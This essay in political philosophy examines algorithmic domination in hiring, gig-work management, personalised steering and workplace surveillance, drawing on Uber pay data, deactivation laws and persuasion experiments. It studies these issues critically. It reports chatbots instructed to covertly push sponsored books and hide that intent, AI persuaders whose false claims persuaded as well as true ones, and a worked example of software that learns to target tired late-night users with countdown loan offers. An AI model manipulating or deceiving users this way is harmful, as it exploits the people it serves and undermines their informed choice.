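The graduate of the unlucky college is a harder case. Gädeke allows that people can be dominated because of something trivial, as when a school bully picks on children who like Star Wars, but only if other children and the staff at least implicitly accept the bullying. Nobody accepts a rule against the college, because nobody knows the models contain one. A defender of the structural view could reply that people do accept the scores, so a low score marks the graduate out. That would be enough for domination if employers came to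 treat people with low scores as not worth listening to. Otherwise the graduate has lost opportunities without losing her standing, and Creel and Hellman's complaint fits her case better than a republican one.

People created the hiring system and could change it, so neither woman's exclusion is bad luck in the way that a flood is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that dominated people typically have reason to resent both the dominator and the institutions that make domination possible. So the older applicant could have a republican complaint about the hiring system even if Pettit is right that only agents dominate.

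### What each diagnosis recommends

If only agents can dominate, the obvious remedy is to restrain them, for instance by requiring vendors to justify their models and employers to hear appeals. That should help when one vendor supplies every employer. But ten employers using similar models could each hear the same applicant's appeal, run their software again and reject her.

Creel and Hellman would rather disrupt the pattern of exclusion than make each decision less arbitrary. They want the state to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, and they suggest adding some randomness to decisions. Suppose ten employers share a model, and each sends a randomly chosen tenth of the applicants it rejects to a human recruiter. Someone whom the model rejects at all ten would have a chance of $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, that at least one recruiter reads her application. The employers would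 have to pay for the extra reading.

Regulators would also need information that no single employer has. Bone and colleagues want them to measure how strongly different firms' biases correlate. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately, because averages can hide discrimination. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants about 90% as often as white applicants, and American guidelines call for scrutiny when that ratio is below 80%. But in about 11% of the positions with enough data, the ratio was below 80% by a statistically significant margin.

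Those who blame deeper structures want people to have more say in them. Maas calls for laws that give citizens "participation teeth", an enforceable role in decisions about how AI systems are built and used. Gädeke (2021), in *Who Should Fight Domination?*, warns that people can unwillingly reproduce domination in the name of justice. That could happen if employers and vendors redesigned hiring on applicants' behalf but gave applicants no power over the result. Hoeksema (2024), in *Digital Sovereignty, the Private Sector, and a Social Republican Alternative*, criticises the European Union's digital plans for relying too heavily on large technology companies, and would put more emphasis on public media platforms and a digital commons that communities would own and govern together.

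However, public control could make sector-wide exclusion worse. If a democratically run agency supplied one scoring model to all ten employers, applicants might have an equal say in how it worked, but half of them would still get ten rejections. To avoid this, the agency could commission several substantially different models or let some applicants through at random. Employers would then sometimes interview people whom the best model had ranked lower. On Benn and Lazar's view, people have to settle together questions such as how much accuracy to give up for more varied decisions.

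## Algorithmic management of drivers, couriers and warehouse workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign and price work, and to monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms rely on it most heavily, and large warehouses use it alongside human supervisors. A platform company is easy to identify as the holder of power, unlike ten employers who each reject the same applicant. The dispute is over whether workers who are free to quit are dominated at all, and whether software makes their position worse than a human boss would.

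### Bosses as masters

In the nineteenth century, American labour republicans called wage-earners unfree. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) takes three kinds of domination from Alex Gourevitch's history of these writers. First, people without property have to work for some employer, though not any particular one. Second, because they need the job, the employer can dictate the contract. Third, during the working day, a boss decides what they do, judges how well they do it, and rewards or punishes them.

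Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) makes a related argument that modern firms govern their workers, since they give orders and back them with penalties. She calls this government private because the people under it have no say in it and their bosses don't have to explain themselves. She criticizes the habit of treating only the state as a threat to liberty.

Some republicans disagree. Muldoon and Raekstad note that Pettit and Robert Taylor think workers can have considerable control over their work if markets are open and competitive or if everyone has a basic income. The disagreement is mostly about how labour markets work, because both sides accept that a worker with no alternative to her job is in her boss's power.

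Muldoon and Raekstad define algorithmic domination as subjection to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, at least in part. "Directly" means that instructions can reach the worker without a human interpreting them first. In a gig company, the dominators are still the owners and managers, who chose the software and keep it running, so Muldoon and Raekstad leave open whether only agents can dominate. They argue that software increases three powers that bosses already had: to control information, to decide who does which task and how, and to assess workers and reward or punish them.

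Part of this argument depends on counting changes in pay as interference. For Muldoon and Raekstad, a company that lowers the return on one of a driver's options replaces it with a worse one, just as a penalty would, and software can do this continuously. A critic could reply that a badly paid trip is only an offer, and that a stranger who offers someone £5 to move a sofa, having offered £10 yesterday, hasn't interfered with her. But a driver who bought a car because of last year's rates depends on her relationship with the company, which sets its terms and may be able to penalise her for refusing. Still, a price that falls because fewer people want rides seems different from a price that the company can set as it likes, and Muldoon and Raekstad's definition of interference covers both.

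### Monitoring and the allocation of work

Algorithmic management starts with monitoring, which produces the records that later steps use. In Amazon's French warehouses, employees carry scanners that record their work item by item. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined the company €32 million over this system. Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reported that the regulator objected to indicators of inactivity and scanning speed, and to the amount of data the company kept.

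Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which cut the fine to €15 million in December 2025. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court accepted all three disputed indicators. One flags two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart when an employee is storing items, which the court saw as a way to catch mistakes, not a speed limit. Another flags a scanner inactive for more than ten minutes, and the third covers the moments just before and after a break. But the court agreed with the regulator that Amazon had no good reason to keep every indicator for 31 days.

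The choices exposed here are small, such as when to pause and how fast to work. Amazon sets the thresholds, but not entirely at will. The court relied on the fact that ten minutes is a long time, so a one-minute threshold would invite another case. This external check is real but slow, since the inspections took place in 2019. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), the court asked whether the indicators went further than the company's legitimate interests required. It did not decide whether employees should have a say in the thresholds, which would be the question under the control account.

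Unless a law intervenes, ride-hailing companies decide what drivers know about a trip before accepting it. Muldoon and Raekstad cite an early study of Uber in which drivers saw a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so they couldn't avoid a trip that would leave them stranded across town. Colorado now requires platforms to disclose the fare, distance and direction before a driver accepts.

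The company also decides what happens to drivers who refuse trips. Muldoon and Raekstad report that low acceptance rates may lead to dismissal, but Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023) lists acceptance rates among the things that don't lead to drivers losing their accounts. Some British drivers suspect that the app sends them fewer trips after they turn one down, but they have no way to check.

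### Pay after Uber's new pricing system

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied pay at Uber. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers obtain their data, and analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024, using records that the drivers had a legal right to demand from Uber.

Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

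| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per hour logged on and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average pay per hour on a trip or on the way to one | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after. They are before fuel, insurance and repairs, which drivers pay for themselves. Pay fell by about 14% on the first measure and 3% on the second. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The main cause was that drivers spent more time waiting. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that waiting time counts as work, but Uber still pays only from when a driver sets off for a pickup, so extra drivers cost it very little.

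Uber's mean share per trip has stayed stable, but the way fares are divided has changed. Uber takes a larger share of expensive trips and sometimes loses money on cheap ones. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. So Uber's statement that its average cut hasn't changed can be true even if it keeps a larger share of total fares.

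Binns and colleagues also tested whether one year's trips could predict the next year's pay, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model built on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but one built on 2022 data scored about −54 for 2023. That score is so extreme that changes in Uber's records may partly explain it. A model built on 2023 data then scored 0.89 for 2024, which suggests that drivers could learn the new system in time, though they would still have no say in the next one.

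These drivers had all signed up with an organisation that campaigns against platforms, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 UK drivers. The study also can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay, since Uber was also recruiting and passenger demand was changing. But Uber's ability to replace the whole pay system doesn't depend on those estimates. Apart from legal minimums such as the minimum wage, the company alone could change the pay rule, which affects drivers' choice of how to earn a living.

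### Ratings, targets and closed accounts

Ratings give passengers some power over drivers. Muldoon and Raekstad say that drivers are at the mercy of customers' whims, and they cite interviews in which drivers whose ratings fell below 4.7 out of 5 feared for their jobs. But a single passenger's rating has little effect. If the app averages the last 500 ratings, a driver with all fives would need 38 one-star ratings to fall below 4.7. Passengers don't coordinate their ratings, so they don't act as a team. The company gives the ratings their force by setting the cut-off and the consequences of falling below it.

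A single passenger's report of dangerous driving may be enough to get a driver's account closed, and the driver may not learn exactly what the allegation is. An Uber spokesperson told Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* that the company tries to give drivers enough detail to respond without identifying the passenger. Some secrecy is fair, since a passenger may have good cause to fear a driver who knows where she lives. But when details are withheld from the driver, that is a reason to let somebody independent see the evidence.

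Warehouses manage workers through quotas much as platforms do through ratings. An employee who has to meet a quota may risk her job by taking time to use the toilet. Employers set the quotas, but the law can limit how they use them. According to a California Senate committee's analysis, employers in the state may not punish workers for missing a quota that leaves no time to use the bathroom or follow safety rules.

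Deactivation, the platforms' term for closing an account, puts a worker's whole income at risk. Seattle passed the first American law that let ride-hailing drivers challenge a deactivation in arbitration. *Deactivation with and without Representation* evaluates the law using a survey of 134 drivers, focus groups with 16, and about 1,400 case records from July 2021 to January 2023. According to The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025), the study showed that about 80% of the drivers who sought help got their accounts back, including three-quarters of those suspected of endangering a customer. Half of them waited at least 11 weeks, long enough for a driver who normally clears $700 a week to lose $7,700.

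Drivers with a good case were probably more likely to seek help, so the 80% can't be read as the error rate for all deactivations. A company may also restore an account even if it was right to suspend it. But a system in which most people who challenge a decision win, after losing months of income, gives them too little protection at the start.

Evidence from New York is more contested. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* reports that the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund surveyed 341 drivers and concluded that appeals were largely ineffective. The Independent Drivers Guild called the responses suspect and said it had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of its cases. Uber could not confirm the number. Both accounts could be broadly right if appeals work mainly for drivers with representation.

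### Would a human supervisor be better?

Software can record every movement and reprice every job for thousands of workers at once, while a human supervisor gets tired and can watch only a limited number of people. Muldoon and Raekstad add that communication is mostly one-way. A courier who knows that a restaurant is always late can explain this to a human dispatcher, who may make an allowance. On an app, she may get a template reply and not know whether a person read her message.

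Muldoon and Raekstad distinguish two effects of algorithmic management. It increases the degree of domination because workers can't question decisions, and it makes the domination harsher because there is no manager who might relent. The harshness varies between companies. Binns and colleagues mention an ethnographic study of Wolt, a food delivery company, which found that couriers thought its software less despotic than Uber's. A republican would welcome the milder treatment but would still ask whether Wolt's couriers could do anything if it ended.

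Human supervisors can also be petty, prejudiced or predatory. A dispatcher can save the best routes for his friends, and a foreman can punish a woman who turned him down. Software that applies the same rule to everyone removes some of these opportunities for abuse, as Sparks and Jayaram hope it will in government offices. Lovett's rule account explains why this matters even if workers had no part in writing the rule. A worker who knows that the system flags ten minutes of inactivity, and that nobody can lower the limit for her alone, is better protected from a hostile foreman than one whose foreman decides what counts as slacking.

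This protection disappears if the rule is so strict that nearly everybody breaks it. Suppose a warehouse's software flags 300 of its 1,000 workers in a month and managers discipline ten of them. A foreman can pick a worker he dislikes from the 300 and use the computer record to justify his choice. Pay that varies from trip to trip and driver to driver protects workers even less, because they can't tell what the rule is. In an earnings call that Binns and colleagues quote, Uber's chief executive described the aim as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

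Software can protect workers from a capricious supervisor if they know the rules and can meet them, and if the rules also bind managers, but it can't by itself protect workers from whoever writes the rules. Muldoon and Raekstad point to CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives with its own dispatch software. The software matches couriers to orders and calculates routes much as a commercial program does, but the couriers own the business and can decide what the software should optimise. Muldoon and Raekstad concede that such cooperatives may struggle against larger rivals, and that their managers could come to dominate members who don't take part in decisions.

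### Consent, flexibility and other apps

Drivers agree to the platform's terms, and nobody forces them to log on. One driver says that when he complained to Uber about its cut, the company told him he had accepted the price by taking the trip after seeing it. Another driver told Binns and colleagues that everyone had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Consent can make a power legitimate, as when Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard on terms she chose and can have it back with a day's notice. Uber's drivers accepted terms that the company had written and that largely let it go on setting the terms, and they couldn't return to the old ones.

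Flexibility is a stronger point in the platforms' favour. Shaf Hussain, a London courier in Resilience's *Gigification* (2025), complains that gig workers have no rights or protection but doubts that he could ever work for someone again. "I've not got any human boss on me," he says. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) connects the appeal of platforms with stories of self-empowerment and entrepreneurship that American culture idolises. Some workers may well believe these flattering stories, but Hussain doesn't seem to, since he says outright that the companies control him. Choosing one's hours is a real freedom, and a republican can want to keep it while objecting to the company's power over pay and dismissal. For example, a rule requiring good reasons for closing an account wouldn't force anyone to work fixed shifts.

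Many couriers also use several apps, which makes each company less able to hurt them. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* describes Steve McDougall, a courier who delivered for two companies. When one cut him off, he worked overtime for the other and earned 70% of his previous income. This supports Pettit and Taylor's view that competition protects workers, but losing 30% of one's income while working longer hours is still reason enough to fear a company. Anderson, who doubts that the freedom to quit protects workers much, remarks that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians were free to emigrate. The comparison is mostly unfair to employers, since changing jobs is usually easier than changing countries, but how much easier depends on what the worker would lose.

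### Laws against dismissal by software

Legislators and courts have concentrated on the last step, dismissal. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. European data protection law restricts the use of software alone to make decisions that seriously affect someone. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. A company therefore can't escape the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

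The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and, if the worker asks, review the decision. These rules also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated management systems or change them substantially. This at least gives workers a voice before a change like dynamic pricing, though they cannot veto it. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

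California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the result. If that person can't, or finds the result misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also notify the employee that it relied on such a system, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

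Human review is only as good as the reviewer's evidence and attention. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* reports that a driver lost three months' work because Uber wrongly judged her licence a forgery. The company insisted that a human had made the mistake. SB 947 lets a reviewer corroborate a result using the same records that the software used, so faulty location data could cause both to err. Interviewing the worker would be a better safeguard, but the law permits this without requiring it.

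Workers can't sue under the No Robo Bosses Act. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, enforcement is up to the labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors. If none of them takes up an employee's case, she can't enforce her right herself. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which would be a negligible expense for a large employer unless the violations were numerous.

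The act also leaves out many of the workers whom software manages most closely. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader bill that covered independent contractors and decisions about hiring, promotion and job assignments. He objected, HR Dive reported, that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The new bill originally protected any "worker" and covered deactivation, but late amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped deactivation, according to the bill texts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Californians voted in 2020 to treat most app-based drivers as independent contractors, so a driver whose account is deactivated will generally have no right to the human review that a warehouse employee will get.

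## Personalised steering of choices

A platform can close a driver's account. It can't give orders to someone who is choosing a book, a loan or a candidate, but it can decide what she sees before she chooses. All her options stay open, so a defender of freedom as non-interference may find nothing to object to. Republicans have to explain how deciding what she sees could give a company power over her.

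### From nudge to hypernudge

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in 2008 for any feature of a choice's setting that predictably changes what people do without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. If a cafeteria manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, more customers take fruit, but anyone who wants cake can still have it. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, described a more powerful kind of nudge, the hypernudge, in which software continuously adjusts the choice environment to each person using data about her.

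Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, it calculates another from her new position and the latest traffic. Yeung describes feedback in three directions: the software adjusts to the person's own behaviour, adjusts to trends across the whole population, and sends data back to the company, which may reuse them for something else. A single change by Facebook can also affect millions of users at once, whereas a hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

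Customers in a cafeteria can also see that the fruit is in front, and they all see the same counter. Someone whose screen differs from everyone else's has nothing to compare it with.

### How the software learns what works

A simple program for steering people repeats five steps:

1. It observes a person's features, $x$, such as her location or the time of day.
2. For each message or ranking $a$ that it could show her, it estimates $Q(x,a)$, the probability that she will do what the company wants.
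3. It usually shows her the option with the highest estimate, but occasionally it picks one at random as an experiment.
4. It records the result, $r$, as 1 if she did what the company wanted and 0 if she didn't.
5. It updates its estimate. If $n$ people with her features have now seen the message, the new estimate is $Q + (r-Q)/n$.

Suppose a lending app has three messages. One compares the cost of its loan with two rivals, another says that many people in the user's town have borrowed, and the third is a countdown to the end of the offer. The app distinguishes people who open it in the daytime from those who open it after midnight. These invented figures give the true share of each group that takes a loan after seeing each message:

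| | Cost comparison | Popular in your town | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime users | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| After-midnight users | 3% | 4% | 9% |

With 10,000 users of each kind, the best single message is the countdown, which produces 1,300 loans. If the app shows the cost comparison by day and the countdown after midnight, it makes 1,500 loans. Choosing at random one time in ten lowers this to about 1,453, but these experiments are worth the lost loans because they let the app correct a bad estimate. Suppose that, by bad luck, only one of the first 50 after-midnight users who saw the countdown took a loan. The app would estimate a 2% borrowing rate and, without experiments, might never show these users the countdown again. Each experiment that shows it updates the estimate. If eight of the first 99 have borrowed and the hundredth does too, the estimate rises from 8.1% to 9%.

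The company can target tired people without anyone there deciding to. The program records that the countdown works after midnight, but not why. Staff still chose the messages, the features and the goal, and they could have told the program to maximise loans that borrowers repay comfortably. Once staff have seen figures like these, the company also has the awareness of its power that Pettit requires of a dominator.

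### When steering is interference

Pettit counts misrepresentation as interference, even though it can leave all of a person's options open. In his 1997 book, he also counts manipulation, such as shaping people's beliefs or desires by deceptive or non-rational means. *Digital Domination* quotes a passage in which his doorkeeper can also jam a door or conceal it. Steering can involve persuasion, filtering, exploitation of weaknesses or deception, and not all of these are interference.

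Persuasion gives someone reasons that she can assess for herself. An accurate comparison of loan costs leaves her options unchanged and helps her judge them, even if the lender shows it to her only because it works on people like her.

Filtering determines what she sees first, or at all. It can't always be interference, because every list has some order and, as Benn and Lazar say, people would be lost on the internet without help finding things. Yeung notes, though, that search engine users rarely look beyond the first page or two. A lender has no duty to list its rivals in its own app. But if a comparison site claims to cover the whole market and puts the cheapest loan on page nine, it has in practice hidden that loan from her.

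It is harder to judge whether exploiting a person's weaknesses counts as interference. Benn and Lazar hold that someone manipulates a person if he changes her behaviour by undermining her ability to choose in line with her goals, for instance by preying on her emotions or passing whims. Such manipulation needn't be secret. A countdown on a loan offer may be truthful, and the user may know why it is there, but it can still rush her into borrowing at one in the morning. Ordinary advertising also appeals to feelings, and it would be odd to call all of it interference. The case for calling an appeal interference is stronger when a company chooses the moment because the person is least able to judge then.

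Deception is the clearest case of interference. If an app's countdown restarts every night, the app misrepresents the option of waiting until tomorrow and interferes with anyone who believes the countdown.

Companies often answer that users agreed to this. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread from person to person, and said they had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that consenting to data use doesn't waive the separate right not to be deceived, and that waiving that right would need specific consent. If a cafeteria put up a sign explaining why the fruit is in front, the nudge would probably work less well.

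### Do recommenders dominate their users?

*Digital Domination* extends its complaint about feeds and advertising systems to companies that never steer anyone on purpose. One example is the American fear that China could use TikTok's feed, through the Chinese company ByteDance, to influence what people believe. *Digital Domination* accepts that recent research has dispelled some fears about feeds radicalising people, but holds that its complaint about power still stands. It also accepts that newspapers and television may have long had similar power.

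Benn and Lazar doubt that most online advertising seriously wrongs the individuals who see it. They distinguish tailoring a message to a person from the much more common practice of targeting a product at people who may want it. Tailoring is objectionable when it relies on concealment. A borrower who learned that the app shows her a countdown and her neighbour a cost comparison might well refuse both. But they think manipulation is worse the more likely it is to succeed and the worse the choice it leads to. Individual advertisements rarely succeed, and people are harder to sway when more is at stake. They make an exception for cases where feeds and advertisements have changed a person's whole picture of the world.

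Benn and Lazar worry more about what they call stochastic manipulation, in which small chances of changing individuals' behaviour add up to a large effect on a group. If a campaign has a 1-in-200 chance of changing each of two million votes, it can expect to change about 10,000. That could decide a close election, though no particular voter was likely to change her mind. This is one of their structural criticisms.

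Low success rates matter to republicans as well, because a dominator must be able to interfere. A company that changes one vote in 200 can't change a given voter's mind at will, but it can hide a post from her at will, which removes an option whether or not she would have chosen it. So *Digital Domination* makes a stronger case that companies control what people see than that they control what people believe. Benn and Lazar were also writing in 2021, mostly about advertisements and feeds. Since then, researchers have tested software that can argue with people.

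### How strong the influence is

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

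| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

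Filtering had little effect here, since the neutral chatbot's result was not significantly higher than the search page's. Most of the difference came from what the persuading chatbot wrote about the books. The stakes were low, however, and the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were not necessarily worse than the others. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those who had used a persuading chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by only about five percentage points.

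*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Elite debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

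The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. That makes it difficult to separate persuasion from deception in practice, because reasons that seem good to someone may be invented.

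The effects also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A change of opinion also does not guarantee a change in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated.

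None of these results shows that personal data made the AI more persuasive, and the largest test suggests that such data add little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models. They personalised some conversations by giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, or by training models on this information plus details such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point. By comparison, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. The University of Oxford (2024) had already reported that GPT-4's best general message on a policy issue was persuasive without targeting.

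*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) found a larger effect in a smaller trial, which involved debates among 900 people. GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed. In an earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 without those data did somewhat better than humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. A trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect, so this is not strong evidence that the data made the difference.

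The much larger experiments deserve more weight, but they tested only personalisation based on facts such as a voter's age and party. They did not test a system that has a record of which of 500 earlier messages she acted on and can wait until after midnight to send the next one. A chatbot also adapts to what someone writes, even if it starts with no data about her. In the 2025 experiments, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, though part of the difference may be due to the extra information in a conversation.

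### What experiments show about power that nobody uses

Researchers have to exercise an influence to measure it, so no experiment can directly observe unused power. But the book experiment comes close. The neutral and persuading chatbots had the same interface and ran on the same models. They differed in their instructions, which participants couldn't see, and the persuading instructions raised the rate at which participants chose sponsored books by 34 percentage points. The operator of an honest shopping assistant could therefore make it persuasive by rewriting a few lines of its instructions. Like the driver whose account the company has never closed, the assistant's users are subject to a power that hasn't been used against them, though they have much less to lose.

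This is evidence that an operator can steer people, at least on average and for a short time. It doesn't show that the operator's power is uncontrolled, which depends on whether a law, a contract or an outside auditor limits what the instructions may contain. It also doesn't show that the power extends to basic liberties. Someone choosing a free e-book may be easier to influence than someone choosing how to vote, and a single conversation has little effect after ten months. An assistant that people consult every day could renew the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

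Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models may also hold power, because they could decide which positions their models argue for. That would give them influence over a political contest even if both sides had equal access to the best system. Republican theorists would object to this power even while the models still argued impartially for everyone.

### Labels, bans and control over ranking

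Labels are the most familiar protection, but they had little effect in the book experiment. With a warning and visible labels, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2%, and the drop was not statistically significant. Those participants may have read the label and still liked the book. But if labels are meant to let people resist the influence, this result is discouraging.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans harmful systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It might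 cover a false countdown that draws poor borrowers into ruinous debt, but it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that covertly promotes e-books, because an unwanted book does little harm. Stochastic manipulation would be hard to prosecute, since someone would have to show that many tiny effects added up to a significant harm.

A ban on certain acts can still reduce domination, because a fine makes it costly to conceal an option, but someone has to detect the offence. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuading chatbot reported noticing any bias, and only 14.6% did when it had instructions to hide its intent, so a regulator who waits for complaints will miss most cases.

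*Digital Domination* recommends giving users more control over what software shows them. Platforms would explain each recommendation and make it easy to override. Many platforms already have a "Not Interested" button, but pressing it may only give the program another piece of data, which the company can weigh as it likes. If a user can't count on the button to move her feed in the direction she wants, she has some influence over the feed but doesn't control it.

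A setting that the company must obey gives a user more control. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, so she can stop most of her personal characteristics from affecting what it recommends. A law could also let her choose the system's goal, such as ranking videos by whether she was glad the next day that she had watched them. The program might be as opaque as before, but it would be working on her terms, as Bob does when he keeps Andrea's key.

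Many people would never use such a setting, and those who did would still live under a government elected by people who hadn't. Benn and Lazar see no easy collective solution. To make feeds promote accurate information, somebody would have to decide what is good for people to see. Leaving that decision to the platforms would add to their power, and Benn and Lazar think giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse.

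Control over ranking also does little to limit a chatbot whose influence comes from what it writes. Who can change the chatbot's instructions matters more. A law could forbid operators to add a sponsor's instructions without the user's agreement, and auditors could check compliance by repeating the book experiment on a live service. They would compare its recommendations with and without the commercial instructions, so they wouldn't have to rely on shoppers to notice the difference.

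## Self-censorship and deference under algorithmic surveillance

Surveillance can change what people do with less effort than steering, which requires a company to do something to each person, even if it only changes what appears on a screen. If people know that software may be scoring them but don't know what lowers the score, many will adjust their behavior in advance, and the people who control the software may never have to act on a score.

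### Adjusting in advance

Suppose an employer uses software to score each employee's "engagement" from their messages, and managers consult the score before deciding on pay rises. The staff know about the score but not how the software calculates it. One employee censors herself by no longer discussing a union with her colleagues. Another starts answering messages at eleven at night because he guesses that quick replies count, so he is conforming to a rule that may not exist. A third praises management's plans in a channel she knows her boss reads. This is ingratiation, because she wants her boss's goodwill and would do the same without the score.

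A secret rule can lead people to avoid far more topics than it penalises. Suppose an employee believes that raising one of ten topics would cost her a £3,000 pay rise, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The expected cost of raising any given topic is then £300. If talking about a topic is worth £200 to her, she avoids all ten, even if she is wrong and none of them counts against her. If the employer published the rule, she would avoid only the penalised topic. But if talking about each topic is worth £400 to her, secrecy has the opposite effect, because she raises all ten, including the one that costs her the rise.

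### The case for a republican account

Hoye and Monaghan (2018), in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, argue that freedom as non-interference can't adequately explain what is wrong with surveillance. John Danaher sets out their argument in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Liberals treat surveillance as a possible interference with privacy, mostly by the state, and ask for oversight and informed consent, so they have little to say about companies whose users have clicked "accept". Followers of Michel Foucault are better at describing how people come to police themselves, but they tend to avoid asking whether this makes anyone less free. If freedom means non-domination, surveillance by either states or companies can make people less free, because people who live under uncontrolled power have reason to adapt to it, whatever they have formally agreed to.

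Danaher compares people under mass surveillance to Nora in *A Doll's House*. Torvald lets her do what she likes within the limits of life as a banker's wife, and she would encounter his power only if she exceeded them. Similarly, a monitoring system may cause no trouble for people whose behaviour looks ordinary. Danaher extends the argument to algocracy, his term for governance in which algorithms structure and constrain what people do. He grants that more defence is needed for one premise, that algocracy makes arbitrary interference possible in important areas of life.

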